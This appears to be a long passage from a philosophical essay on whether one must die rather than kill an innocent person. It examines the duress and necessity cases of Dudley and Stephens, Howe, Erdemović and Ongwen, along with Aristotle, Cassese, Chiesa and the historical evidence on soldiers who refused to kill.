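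Their disagreement shows how little the principle settles by itself. It forbids you to shoot the stranger in the threat case only if shooting her is still wrong when your life depends on it, and people who think no duty applies at that point deny this. Socrates challenges them to explain why danger to the person acting should affect whether an act is unjust, when it doesn't affect what the victim suffers. This challenge doesn't refute their view.

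In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks when fear makes an act involuntary. Nobody wants to throw cargo into the sea, but any sensible captain will do it in a storm to save his ship and crew. Aristotle calls such acts mixed but closer to voluntary, because the captain moves his own limbs and could choose not to. He thinks it is debatable whether a man acts voluntarily when he does something base because a tyrant will otherwise kill his parents and children.

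Aristotle says that people sometimes deserve praise for enduring something painful or base to achieve something great. Sometimes we pardon a person for doing what he ought not to do under pressure "which overstrains human nature and which no one could withstand". But there are perhaps some acts that nobody can be forced to do, and a person "ought rather to face death after the most fearful sufferings" than do them. His example is Alcmaeon, who kills his mother in a play by Euripides. Aristotle finds Alcmaeon's reasons for thinking he was forced to do it absurd.

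Aristotle knew that people do terrible things under threat, but he thought that for some acts "I was forced" is not an acceptable answer. The pardon he describes is what the law now calls an excuse. Lawyers still disagree about whether someone who kills a stranger to save his own life should get this pardon or should have died first. Aristotle doesn't say, and he admits that such questions are hard.

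### What the theories demand

The modern deontological duty not to kill the innocent requires you to let the gunman shoot you in the threat case. In the table, you have 40 years left, all the years are equally good, and nobody else is affected. Its last column describes a common view that includes this duty but no duty to die for strangers.

| Your choice | Act consequentialism | A duty not to kill, but none to die for strangers |
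|---|---|---|
| Die, or let two strangers with 30 years each die | You must die | You may do either |
| Die, or kill a stranger who has 40 years left | You may do either | You must die |
| Die, or kill a stranger who has 30 years left | You must kill | You must die |
| Die, or kill two strangers with 30 years each | You must die | You must die |
| Die together with a friend who has 40 years left, or kill a stranger who has 40 | You must kill | You must die |

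In the rescue case, act consequentialism requires you to give up your life, but the common view doesn't. In the threat case, when you and the stranger have equal prospects, only the common view requires you to die. If you would lose more years than she would, act consequentialism forbids you to die in her place.

Side effects could change the consequentialist's answers. If gunmen learned that nobody obeyed such orders, they would have less reason to give them, and a person who kills a stranger may be too miserable afterwards to get much from the extra years of life. These effects may often be large enough that a consequentialist should tell you to refuse. But her reason would be the effects, whereas a believer in the duty thinks the wrong you would do to the stranger is reason enough to refuse.

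The duty not to kill doesn't require your death itself. It only rules out one way of avoiding it, and if the gun jams, you will have done everything required of you and still be alive. The same is true in the rescue case. Consequentialism requires you to save the two strangers, and you will have met that requirement even if you happen to survive. In both cases, you have to choose an act that you expect to kill you.

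People who accept the duty disagree about how far it extends. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for you, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill a bystander. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that you may divert it to save yourself, but that an onlooker may not divert it for you. Many of them think you may not stop the trolley by throwing the bystander in front of it. This distinction doesn't justify killing the stranger in the threat case, because the gunman wants her dead and you would have to aim at her death to satisfy him.

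The complaint that morality can't require people to die therefore counts equally against the ordinary duty not to kill, and anyone who relies on it must allow Taliaferro's heart patient to take the heart. Few who make the complaint want to go that far. They could say instead that morality can't require you to die *merely because other people would gain more than you lose*. That is a reasonable objection to act consequentialism, but it is no longer about survival. The claim is now that duties to help have a limit that duties not to kill may lack, so it needs the kind of defence that Woollard offers.

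### The lifeboat

English law has long held that a person must die rather than kill the innocent. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, considered a man whose attacker will kill him unless he kills an innocent person. Hale wrote that the man "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent", although he may kill the attacker. Two centuries later, English judges relied on this passage in a case that involved no threat.

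*Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the Queen's Bench Division's judgment in that case, sets out the jury's findings. On 5 July 1884, a storm forced the four-man crew of an English yacht into an open boat 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They were Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks, and Richard Parker, who was seventeen. They had two one-pound tins of turnips and no water. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which they finished on the twelfth. After that they had no food, and their only water was the rain they could catch in their capes.

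On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested sacrificing somebody, and Brooks disagreed. Dudley later proposed drawing lots, and Brooks refused that too. Nobody asked Parker. On the twentieth day the boy was lying in the bottom of the boat, helpless from hunger and from drinking sea water. Dudley prayed for forgiveness, told Parker that his time had come and put a knife into his throat. The three men, including Brooks, lived on his body until a ship rescued them four days later.

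The jury said that it didn't know whether this was murder and asked the High Court of England and Wales to decide. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges held unanimously that it was. The defence had argued that the men acted from necessity, to preserve their lives. Lord Coleridge was answering this argument when he remarked that it may be one's highest duty to sacrifice one's life. He mentioned soldiers in war, a captain's duty to his crew, and a crew's duty to its passengers. He also mentioned the soldiers on the troopship *Birkenhead*, who stayed back while the women and children got into the boats as it sank in 1852.

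These examples contradict the claim that nobody can be obliged to die, but the verdict doesn't depend on them. They concern people whose position gives them a duty to protect others, whereas Dudley and Stephens only had to refrain from killing Parker. Someone who thinks a captain may take the last seat in a lifeboat can still think he may not kill the cabin boy. Dudley was the yacht's captain, so by Coleridge's standards he failed in both his duty to protect Parker and his duty not to kill him.

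The judges also doubted that the killing was necessary. They reasoned that the men might have met a ship the next day, making Parker's death unnecessary, or never met one, making it useless. This overlooks what happened, which was that a ship came after four days, by which time the jury found the men would probably have died without food. A better reason for doubt is the jury's finding that Parker would probably have died before the others. If the men had waited, they might have had the same food without killing anyone, though they couldn't know how long he would last or whether they would outlive him long enough for the food to save them.

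If the killing really was necessary, the case is a harder test of the duty than the threat case, where one person dies whatever you do. Here, all four men would have died if they had obeyed the duty not to kill. An act consequentialist would compare one death with four, and add that the one who was killed would have died anyway.

Coleridge's main answer is that somebody has to judge when such a necessity exists and whose life is worth least, and the people who judge will be the people who benefit. These men chose the youngest and weakest person on the boat. This is a good objection to what they did, but not to a fair lottery that everyone on the boat had agreed to. The judges didn't discuss that possibility at any length. They mentioned an American case about sailors who threw passengers overboard, and thought it strange that the court had wanted a ballot to decide who should be thrown over.

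One of the judges, Grove, pointed out that if the men were entitled to kill Parker, then two of the three survivors would later be entitled to kill the third, and finally the stronger of the last two could kill the weaker, so that three people might die to give the fourth a chance. He evidently thought this absurd. A consequentialist needn't agree, since one survivor is better than none. But she would want good evidence before each killing that no ship would arrive in time, and starving men are unlikely to weigh such evidence well.

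The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. Coleridge had said that if the law seemed too severe, judges should leave mercy to the Sovereign. He conceded that "we are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves", but he refused to treat temptation as an excuse. So in law the two men had neither a justification nor an excuse, yet six months is a sentence one would expect for people with a very good excuse.

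### Killing because someone threatens you

A century later the highest court in Britain had to decide whether threats make a difference. *R v Howe & Bannister*, a summary for law students, reports that Howe, 19, and Bannister, 20, were acting on the orders of an older man named Murray. One night they kicked and punched a naked, sobbing boy of 17 because Murray told them they would get the same treatment if they refused. A third young man then strangled the boy. The next night Murray ordered Howe and Bannister to strangle a 19-year-old, and they did.

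In the House of Lords' *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987), the defendants pleaded duress, the defence that another person's threats made them do it. Five judges refused to allow this defence to a charge of murder, whether the accused did the killing or only helped. Helpers had been able to use it since a 1975 decision.

Lord Hailsham reasoned that an innocent person's life is at least as valuable as one's own, so a man who kills to save himself can't claim to have chosen the lesser evil. He saw no relevant difference between danger from a person and danger from hunger or the sea, so a court that convicted Dudley and Stephens should convict Howe too. He also thought the criminal law should protect innocent lives and set a standard for ordinary people to meet. Lord Mackay found it repugnant that the law might give anyone the right to choose that one innocent person should die rather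 than another.

Much of this reasoning counts against a justification but not against an excuse. If Howe had claimed that he acted rightly, the judges could fairly have replied that the victim's life was worth as much as his. But someone who claims an excuse admits that he chose a greater or equal evil, and he doesn't claim any right to choose. Hailsham's argument about equal lives also fails if the threat is to several people. A father who kills one stranger because kidnappers will otherwise kill his three children has chosen the lesser evil if we simply count lives. The judges' argument about the standard that the law should set is better because it applies to excuses too.

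The rule produces some odd results. According to *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) by the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, duress is a defence to every crime except murder and attempted murder. The courts allow it even for conspiracy to murder. In English law, someone who kills while intending only serious injury is guilty of murder. So a man who is threatened into stabbing someone, meaning to injure him badly but not to kill him, has a defence if the victim lives but not if he dies.

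The American Law Institute published its Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for American states to follow. The Code gives a person a defence if someone used or threatened unlawful force against him or another, and "a person of reasonable firmness" in his situation could not have resisted. It makes no exception for murder, although many states have kept one. The test is close to Aristotle's standard for pardon, but Aristotle's is stricter because it requires pressure that no one could withstand.

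This defence covers threats but not hunger, so it would not have helped Dudley and Stephens. They would have had to rely on a separate section of the Code, which justifies an act that avoids a greater harm than it causes. Killing one person to save three might have met that test, if the killing was necessary. The section does not justify killing in the threat case, because the harms are equal.

Reformers in England have proposed a rule close to the American position, but the law has not changed. In 2006 the Law Commission recommended that duress should be a complete defence to murder if the killer faced death or life-threatening harm and an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done the same. It argued that such a killer has a stronger claim to an excuse than someone who kills because of provocation or a mental disorder, which already reduce murder to manslaughter. The accused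 would have to prove duress, because the defence is easy to invent and hard to disprove. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth objected that nobody should be convicted for failing to prove his innocence, and that threats may be as hard for a defendant to prove as for a prosecutor to disprove.

The government didn't adopt the proposal. The Commission reopened the subject in August 2025, when it asked for evidence on duress, and in June 2026 it published proposals on homicide offences, including a new verdict of "murder with a partial defence" that would let judges choose the sentence. That verdict could suit people who kill under duress, but the Commission has not yet proposed using it for them. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide*, it plans to consult on defences in the summer of 2027 and publish its final report in 2028, so the rule in *Howe* stands for now.

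### Does the law punish people for not being heroes?

Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in England, so a person who shoots a stranger because someone is holding a gun to his head receives the same basic sentence as a contract killer. Critics say this punishes him for failing to be a hero. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought it hypocritical to hold someone to a standard that his judges couldn't say they would meet themselves, which Coleridge had admitted doing. Hailsham didn't deny that the standard was heroic, but said he had known too many ordinary people act heroically to accept a law that protected the coward instead of the victim.

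Refusing to kill an innocent person to save your own life is a duty rather than an act of heroism, since we think of not killing people as the least that anyone owes to others. Urmson's soldier, who throws himself on a grenade, gives up his own life, which nobody could have demanded of him. If you refuse to shoot a stranger to save yourself, you give her nothing that she didn't already have. Thousands of people die waiting for organs. Each of them might in principle have lived by having somebody killed, but we don't call them heroes for not arranging it.

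Most patients who need an organ are never seriously tempted to kill for one, since no gunman is threatening them and very few could get away with murder. The comparison shows that the duty is a minimum, but not that it is always easy to fulfil. Refusing the gunman may take as much courage as jumping on a grenade, but that difficulty doesn't remove the duty.

A duty to die rather than kill an innocent person doesn't imply that the law should treat everyone who fails to meet it as an ordinary murderer. Critics of the Commission's 2006 proposal mostly accepted this. The lawyer Jonathan Rogers thought that people who kill under duress decide that one innocent life is worth more than another, a decision "that is not theirs to make", but he wanted them convicted of a lesser degree of murder, with no automatic prison sentence. The legal scholar William Wilson suggested a separate offence that would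 not call the killer a murderer but would still record his responsibility for an innocent person's death. The Commission wanted the killer acquitted, but on the ground that he was excused. The three disagreed about how the law should treat the killer, but none of them argued that a person in danger owes nothing to the person he kills.

A test of reasonable firmness also wouldn't excuse every killing that saves the killer's life. A jury could ask how many people the killer killed, how certain the threat was and whether he could have got away. It might well excuse a man who obeyed with a gun at his head, but still convict Howe and Bannister of the second killing if they could have gone to the police in the day between the two.

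## Killing on orders under threat of death

People who think morality no longer binds us when our survival is at stake often cite soldiers who shoot civilians because their own side would otherwise shoot them. Such a soldier's situation resembles the threat case, except that the person threatening him is also his commander. When he says afterwards that he was following orders, he may mean that someone with authority told him to shoot, or that he would have been killed if he hadn't. Lawyers call the first defence superior orders and the second duress.

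### Authority and survival

The defences of superior orders and duress often arise together, but they needn't. An officer may order a massacre and threaten reluctant men with nothing worse than a transfer, and a private with no authority may threaten to shoot a comrade who won't join in. According to *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), a soldier must refuse a plainly illegal order. If his superior then repeats it and threatens to kill or maim him, he may plead duress, and the order no longer matters legally. A soldier who obeyed at once can't plead duress by pointing to what might have happened if he had refused.

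Orders can matter morally because the person giving them may know more than the person receiving them. A gunner told to shell a building usually can't check who is inside, and may reasonably trust someone who can. This reason doesn't apply to a soldier ordered to shoot a row of civilians with their hands tied, because he can see whom he would be killing. An officer's authority also doesn't strengthen the argument that the danger of death cancels the duty not to kill. If that argument is right, it applies equally when a robber makes the threat.

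The Allies' charter for the Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis rejected the defence of superior orders, and allowed judges to consider orders only when deciding the punishment. In their 1946 judgment, the judges added that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", rather than whether an order existed. The United Nations' International Law Commission included this idea in its Nuremberg Principles of 1950. Under Principle IV, a person who acts on orders is still responsible under international law, provided that a moral choice was in fact possible to him.

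The principle rules out obedience to orders as a defence, but it is unclear how far it excuses someone who kills to survive. A soldier with a pistol at his head can still choose to die, just as Aristotle's captain could have kept his cargo and sunk. If that counts as a moral choice, the proviso protects hardly anyone. If a moral choice is one we could fairly expect a person to make, the proviso may protect many people, but we then need to know what we can fairly expect of someone who must kill or die. Li (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Li*, calls the test a little vague and points out that the Nuremberg judges never applied it.

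American judges at Nuremberg soon afterwards were more definite. They were trying the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, SS units that had killed about a million people in the occupied Soviet Union. The judges said that no law requires an innocent man to give up his life to avoid committing a crime that he condemns, and that no court would punish someone forced at gunpoint to "pull a lethal lever". This is close to Hobbes's view that terror of immediate death removes the obligation. The principle didn't help the defendants, because the judges found that they had not been forced to kill.

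### Branjevo farm

Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Croat, is the best-known example of a soldier who probably was forced to kill. *Law in the Heart of Darkness* (Brooks 2003) describes him as an unwilling soldier who had drifted through three other forces during the break-up of Yugoslavia. In 1994, with his wife pregnant and his savings almost gone, he joined the Bosnian Serb army. He asked for the 10th Sabotage Detachment because it included Croats and wasn't a combat unit.

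On 16 July 1995, a few days after the Bosnian Serbs captured the town of Srebrenica, the detachment went to the Branjevo collective farm near Pilica. The soldiers learned why only when buses arrived carrying Muslim men and boys in civilian clothes. Their orders were to line up the prisoners with their backs turned and shoot them. Erdemović later told judges that he refused and asked whether his commander was normal. He said he was told, "If you are sorry for them, stand up, line up with them", and that they would then kill him too.

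Erdemović took part. During the shooting he recognised an elderly man who had once helped save some Serbs, and asked his commander to spare the man. The commander refused because he wanted no witnesses. Buses kept arriving with more prisoners. By the end of the day the detachment had killed about 1,200 people, and Erdemović thought he might have shot 70 or 80 of them himself.

He told his story to a French newspaper and said he wanted to tell it in The Hague, where the United Nations had set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). His confession was the only evidence against him. In May 1996 he pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, but said he had been forced to commit it. The judges sentenced him to ten years in prison. They refused to reduce the sentence because of the threat, since nobody else had confirmed it.

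Five appeal judges then had to decide whether duress could be a complete defence, since a man can't properly plead guilty while claiming something that would make him innocent. According to the ICTY's *Erdemovic Case* (1997), a press release issued on the day of the ruling, they decided by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. They also ruled, by four votes to one, that Erdemovic hadn't properly understood his plea and should plead again before different judges.

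Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and in March 1998 the new judges sentenced him to five years in prison. They accepted his account of the threat. Brooks reports that the prosecutors also agreed that his commander would probably have shot him and had already shot another man in the unit for disobedience.

### Why the majority refused the defence

McDonald and Vohrah (1997), in *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah*, examined how the laws of 28 countries treat duress as a defence. Fifteen, including France, Germany, Mexico and the former Yugoslavia, had civil-law systems, which follow the legal codes of continental Europe. Their codes generally allow the defence for every crime. The judges grouped another eight countries with English common law. Most of these exclude murder from the defence, though South African law was unsettled and a few American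 states allow it. The remaining five were Japan, China, Morocco, Somalia and Ethiopia. Ethiopia's code gives a complete defence only to someone physically forced to act, while a person who gives in to threats may receive a lighter penalty or none.

The division is less clear than this suggests. Six of the codes, including those of Italy, Norway and Japan, require the harm done to be proportionate to the harm avoided, and a court may decide that killing an innocent person never meets this condition. McDonald and Vohrah describe a Norwegian case from the end of the Second World War, in which three policemen had to help execute a man whom a Nazi court had condemned. The Norwegian judges accepted that the policemen would have been shot for refusing, but refused to call the killing lawful.

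McDonald and Vohrah could find only one principle behind all these laws, that someone who commits a crime under duress is less to blame and deserves less punishment. That didn't settle whether he should be convicted, so they considered the purpose of international law, which in wartime is above all to protect people who can't protect themselves. English judges had feared that gang leaders could win immunity for their men by threatening them, and McDonald and Vohrah reasoned that the danger is greater when commanders can threaten whole armies. They also thought that soldiers, who accept a risk of death as part of their job, must resist threats more firmly than civilians.

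Li reached the same result through different reasoning. From the trials of German industrialists who had used forced labour, he derived a general rule that duress is a complete defence, but he found an exception for very serious crimes such as killing civilians or prisoners. He argued that allowing the defence in those cases would encourage subordinates to kill and help the superiors who wanted the killing done.

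These arguments about deterrence are weaker than they look. As both Hobbes and Kant saw, a punishment that may come later can't deter someone who will otherwise be killed now. Erdemović's commander could have made him shoot no matter what the law said about duress. A strict rule might still give soldiers a reason to avoid murderous units, or to desert them before being ordered to kill. But it may also discourage people who killed under duress from confessing. Without Erdemović's confession, the prosecutors would have had no case against him, and it would have taken longer for a member of the firing squads to admit what had happened.

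McDonald and Vohrah denied that they were demanding heroism. English judges must impose a life sentence for murder, but judges at the ICTY could reduce a sentence as far as they liked, even to nothing. Cassese answered that a court that convicts a man, however light the sentence, still tells him that he acted criminally and should have done something else. If the court goes so far as not to record a conviction, he asked, how does that differ from an acquittal? He is right that the sentence can't settle the matter, because treating Erdemović very gently is compatible with holding that he should have let himself be shot.

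### If the victims will die anyway

Cassese, one of the two dissenters on duress, thought that international law did have a general rule. He set four conditions:

- The person acted under an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
- There was no adequate way of escaping it.
- The crime was not out of proportion to the harm threatened.
- The person had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

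The fourth condition excludes someone who freely joins a group knowing that it exists to commit such crimes. Cassese wanted a trial to determine whether Erdemović's detachment was such a group. He also thought judges should consider a soldier's rank, since a private has less freedom than a general, and whether the soldier confessed at the first opportunity, since an early confession suggests that he hadn't wanted to commit the crime.

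Proportion is the hardest condition to meet. Cassese conceded that someone who kills one person to save himself might never meet it, because no judge can say that one death is a lesser evil than another. But he thought a member of a firing squad might be in a different position. If the others will shoot the prisoners whatever he does, he isn't choosing between his life and theirs. Cassese gave the example of a van driver who has unknowingly brought prisoners to a place of execution. The killers want him too deeply implicated to talk, so they tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or die himself. The prisoner will die in either case, and Cassese doubted that society could reasonably expect the driver to die too.

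He found support in cases after the Second World War. An Italian court acquitted an officer named Masetti, who had commanded an execution squad under threat, partly because his own death would have been "to no avail". German courts acquitted several members of firing squads. In a Canadian trial, the defendants claimed that they had killed a wounded airman to save themselves, but not that he would have died anyway, and the court rejected the defence in principle. The Norwegian policemen don't fit this pattern, because the condemned man would presumably have died even if they had not taken part.

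An act consequentialist would put Cassese's point as a calculation. Suppose everyone at Branjevo had equally many good years ahead of them. If Erdemović obeyed, 1,200 people would die. If he refused and the other soldiers did his share of the shooting, 1,201 would die. Refusing would add one death, his own, and save nobody, so act consequentialism would require him to obey.

This is awkward for anyone who cites soldiers like Erdemović as evidence against consequentialism, because consequentialism requires Erdemović to live, while the traditional duty not to kill requires him to die.

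The calculation changes if refusing might save somebody. In the table, Erdemović dies if he refuses, whether or not the others go on shooting.

| What refusing would achieve | Deaths if he obeys | Expected deaths if he refuses | What act consequentialism requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 1,201 | Obey |
| A 1 in 2,000 chance of stopping the massacre | 1,200 | 1,200.4 | Obey |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the massacre | 1,200 | 1,199.8 | Refuse |
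| Enough delay for two prisoners to escape | 1,200 | 1,199 | Refuse |

With so many victims, he would have to refuse if there were a better than 1 in 1,200 chance that refusing would stop the killing at the start. Nobody could estimate so small a chance on the spot. A refusal might shame the other soldiers into stopping, but watching their commander shoot a comrade might also make them more obedient. So the consequentialist's confident answer depends on assuming that refusing is almost certain not to help.

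The assumption is least safe when several people are reluctant. In 1921 a German court tried two men who had helped to kill survivors of the *Llandovery Castle*, a ship their submarine had sunk. They said that their commander, Patzig, would have enforced his order with a weapon. The court answered that if his subordinates had refused, Patzig would have had to give up, because he couldn't have concealed the sinking without their help. Suppose that one officer threatens ten armed soldiers, none of whom wants to shoot. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have carried out the massacre without him. But if all ten refuse, the officer may be unable to carry out either the massacre or his threat. Under act consequentialism, the ten should refuse if they can agree to do so, but each should obey as long as he expects the others to obey.

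Li thought it absurd that the argument would justify every member of the group. A defender can reply that it justifies only those who acted under threat, so the officer and any willing killers remain guilty. But counting consequences doesn't limit the justification in that way. Suppose a soldier whom nobody has threatened joins the squad for a day's extra pay. The same 1,200 people die, and he is slightly better off. If only consequences count, he has done the right thing, and any enjoyment he took in the shooting would count further in favour of his act.

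A consequentialist can answer that we should condemn the volunteer because he is dangerous and because paying him encourages others. That may be true, but his fault lies in what he did to the people he shot, which was wrong even if he never hurts anyone again. They had a claim that he not kill them, and someone else's readiness to do it didn't cancel that claim. If this is right about the volunteer, it is also right about Erdemović, because the threat gave him a much better reason to shoot but didn't change his victims' claim.

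So the calculation counts against act consequentialism more than it justifies Erdemović. But the pointlessness of refusing may still matter. Most people would judge him more harshly if his refusal would have saved all 1,200. They may think that he had an excuse, or even that the duty not to kill is weaker when observing it won't prolong anyone's life. But someone who takes the second view no longer treats the duty as strict, and must explain why it isn't also weaker for the man who shoots for pay.

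McDonald and Vohrah had another objection to Cassese's exception, which they called a "half-way house". If we acquit a man because we can't expect ordinary people to choose death, it shouldn't matter whether his death would have saved the victims, since most people would find it just as hard to die either way. A father who shoots innocent people because someone will otherwise kill his child may have done what nearly every parent would do, but Cassese's exception wouldn't help him if his victims could have lived had he refused.

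### A wrong that can be excused

In *Duress, Demanding Heroism and Proportionality* (2008), the American legal scholar Luis Chiesa argues that both groups of judges made the same mistake of treating duress as a justification when it is an excuse. McDonald and Vohrah relied on the reasoning of the judges in *Howe*, and Cassese wanted proof that shooting the prisoners was the lesser evil. An excuse does not require that the defendant had a right to kill or that the killing was the lesser evil.

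Chiesa also thinks that Cassese's count of deaths leaves out a separate evil, which is that the van driver who shoots a prisoner helps the killers commit their crime. He cites Kamm's argument that being forced to help produce an evil compromises a person's moral integrity. Chiesa isn't sure that this is enough to make shooting the greater evil, and he thinks we needn't decide.

Chiesa's own test is whether the community can find the choice understandable enough to exempt the person from punishment. Two things count against Erdemović. A soldier has a duty to protect civilians, even at some risk to himself, and it is harder to sympathise with someone who kills dozens of people than with someone who kills one. Chiesa thinks that a person who kills hundreds to save himself would normally have no excuse at all. But he holds that the fact that Erdemović couldn't have saved anybody outweighs all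 this. In his view, Erdemović did wrong, but the court should have acquitted him because it would be too harsh to punish him for not giving up his life in a symbolic protest.

This is the most persuasive verdict on the case, although Chiesa doesn't fully answer the objection about the half-way house. If excuses depend on how much pressure a person is under, it is unclear why it matters that the prisoners would die anyway. One possible reply uses Bruno's model, with its invented numbers. On that model, a threat excuses a wrong only if the reasons against the act don't outweigh the threat by too much. Part of the reason against shooting a prisoner is that he will lose the rest of his life, and that part almost disappears if he has only minutes left. The wrong of being the one who kills him remains. That may still be enough to make the shooting wrong, but the margin is small enough for a threat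 of death to excuse it. The father whose victims could have lived would then need an excuse for a greater wrong, and might reasonably have one because the life at stake was his child's.

An excuse of this kind gives little support to the survival claim, because it implies that Erdemović owed it to the prisoners not to shoot them, even though he would have been killed for refusing, and that anyone able to stop him would have been right to do so.

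### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, covers obeying orders and acting to survive in separate articles. Under Article 33, a superior's order is a defence only if the person was legally obliged to obey it, the person didn't know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the article could not have helped Erdemović with the first charge he admitted.

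Duress under Article 31(1)(d) requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the person or to someone else. The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control, so the article also covers cases like the lifeboat. The person must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he wants to avoid.

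The article makes no exception for killing, so it departs from the majority's ruling in *Erdemović*. It may protect you in the threat case, because the death you cause is no greater a harm than your own, although judges could still find it unreasonable to kill a stranger to save yourself. How the article would apply to Erdemović is less clear. If the harm he intended was 70 deaths, it was far greater than his own death. If judges counted only the deaths that wouldn't have happened without him, he caused no greater harm. The wording leaves open which comparison to make, so Cassese's argument could come up again.

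The court considered duress at length in the case of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army. This Ugandan rebel group abducted him on his way to school in the 1980s, when he was about nine. As an adult he led attacks on camps for displaced people, and he forced women and girls to live as his so-called wives. His lawyers argued that he had spent his life under threat of death from the group's leader, Joseph Kony, who had killed people for disobeying him or trying to escape.

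In February 2021 the judges convicted Ongwen of 61 crimes committed between 2002 and 2005. They found that he had faced no threat of imminent death or serious harm at the time. By then he was a senior commander who sometimes ignored or disputed Kony's orders, and he could have left, as others had. The judges held that a general danger that Kony might punish him one day was not enough for duress. They took his childhood into account and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The appeal judges upheld the convictions and the sentence in December 2022.

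The judges found no sufficient threat, so they didn't have to decide how many people someone may kill to escape such a threat. The case still illustrates the difference between facing an immediate threat and living among violent people. Ongwen's abduction may be a strong reason to pity him and to punish him less. But it doesn't show that on any particular day he had to choose between attacking a camp and dying, and he can claim that he killed to survive only if he faced that choice.

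### Did soldiers die for refusing?

The evidence from Nazi Germany suggests that this choice was much rarer than defendants said. In 1947 a British court tried 18 men over the murder of 50 Allied airmen who had escaped from the prison camp Stalag Luft III. Some of the accused said that they would have been put to death for disobeying and their families punished. The prosecutor challenged the defence to produce an example of this, and Cassese reports that it produced none. Cassese relied on German acquittals as legal precedents but seriously doubted their facts. He thought that German soldiers and policemen who refused to kill usually risked a transfer to the eastern front or some disciplinary penalty rather than death.

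For a book published in 1967, the German criminologist Herbert Jäger examined about a hundred reported refusals to take part in such killings and found no proven case of a man losing his life for refusing. In 1988 the American historian David Kitterman published a study of 85 Germans who had refused to execute civilians or prisoners. None was executed for refusing, and more than half suffered no bad consequences. Others were reprimanded, transferred or demoted, and one officer was imprisoned in the Buchenwald concentration camp.

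Kitterman found no executions among 85 cases of refusal. In a random sample, that would make it unlikely that more than about 4 per cent of refusers were executed, but these cases aren't a random sample. A man whose officer shot him on the spot could not describe his refusal after the war, and many records were destroyed. There is still some reason to think that such deaths were rare. Hundreds of defendants and their lawyers had a very strong motive to find an example, but Christopher Browning, a historian of the Holocaust, points out that none of them managed to document one in decades of trials.

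Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is about Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged Germans. In July 1942 it was ordered to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, send those who could work to a camp, and shoot the rest. Before they began, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and Trapp protected them. Others later dropped out or avoided shooting, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those called on to shoot kept going until they had killed about 1,500 people. He relies on interrogations from the 1960s, when the men had reason to play down what they had done, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The offer is well documented, though, so these men weren't killing to stay alive.

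Many other men may have sincerely believed that they would die if they refused. The fear had some basis, since German military courts had at least 15,000 of their own soldiers executed during the war, mostly for desertion and similar offences. Cassese describes a 1954 trial in which a German court acquitted, on the ground of duress, all but one of 19 members of a police company who had shot 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto. Their superiors had made the company watch the trial and execution of two men from the battalion it replaced. A sincere belief can excuse someone even if it is mistaken, and some German courts accepted this defence, which they called putative coercion. But a man who has never tried to refuse, or seen what happens to anyone who does, may find it easier to believe that he has no choice.

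## The comparison with predators

A soldier who kills under threat can blame whoever threatened him. A lion can't, but nobody thinks a lion wicked for killing a zebra, since it would starve otherwise. People therefore cite predators as well as soldiers when they claim that morality stops at survival. Their argument has two premises:

1. A lion that kills to stay alive does nothing wrong.
2. A human being who must kill to stay alive is in the same position as the lion.
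3. So a human being who must kill to stay alive does nothing wrong.

The comparison comes up most often in disputes about eating meat. In *Vegan Ethics*, Andrew4Handel (2018), a pseudonymous member of an online philosophy forum, suggested that behaviour essential for survival can't be subject to the same kind of moral claim as other behaviour, and saw no good reason to judge meat-eaters differently from lions. Another member replied that humans, unlike lions, reason about morality.

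The first premise could mean that the lion is permitted to kill, as a freezing hiker is permitted to break into a cabin. Or it could mean that nothing a lion does is right or wrong, just as it is neither right nor wrong for a landslide to bury a village. The argument requires the first reading because its conclusion is about what human beings may do, but the premise is most obviously true on the second.

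### Hawks, lions and fish

About 2,700 years ago, the Greek poet Hesiod told a fable in *Works and Days* about a hawk carrying off a nightingale. When she cries out, the hawk tells her that only a fool resists someone stronger. *Hesiod's Hawk and the Nightingale* explains that some scholars think the fable describes the world as it is, where might makes right, while others think it shows how people should not behave. The second reading fits a later passage, in which Hesiod gives what is still the usual reply to the predator argument. He tells his brother Perses that Zeus lets fish, beasts and birds eat one another because "right is not in them", but gave right to human beings.

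Callicles, an Athenian in Plato's *Gorgias*, draws the opposite lesson from animals. He thinks weak people invented the rules against taking more than one's share because they were afraid of the strong. He says nature makes it right for the stronger to dominate the weaker, as we can see among animals and in wars like Xerxes's invasion of Greece. He adds that society tames its strongest men from childhood like young lions, until one of them breaks free and tramples on its laws. Socrates answers that the many are stronger than any one man, so by Callicles's own test, the laws they make are naturally just.

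The hawk and Callicles both appeal to strength, not survival. The hawk says that he will eat the nightingale or let her go, as he pleases, and Xerxes, Callicles' example, didn't need Greece to live. In the threat case, the strongest person is the gunman.

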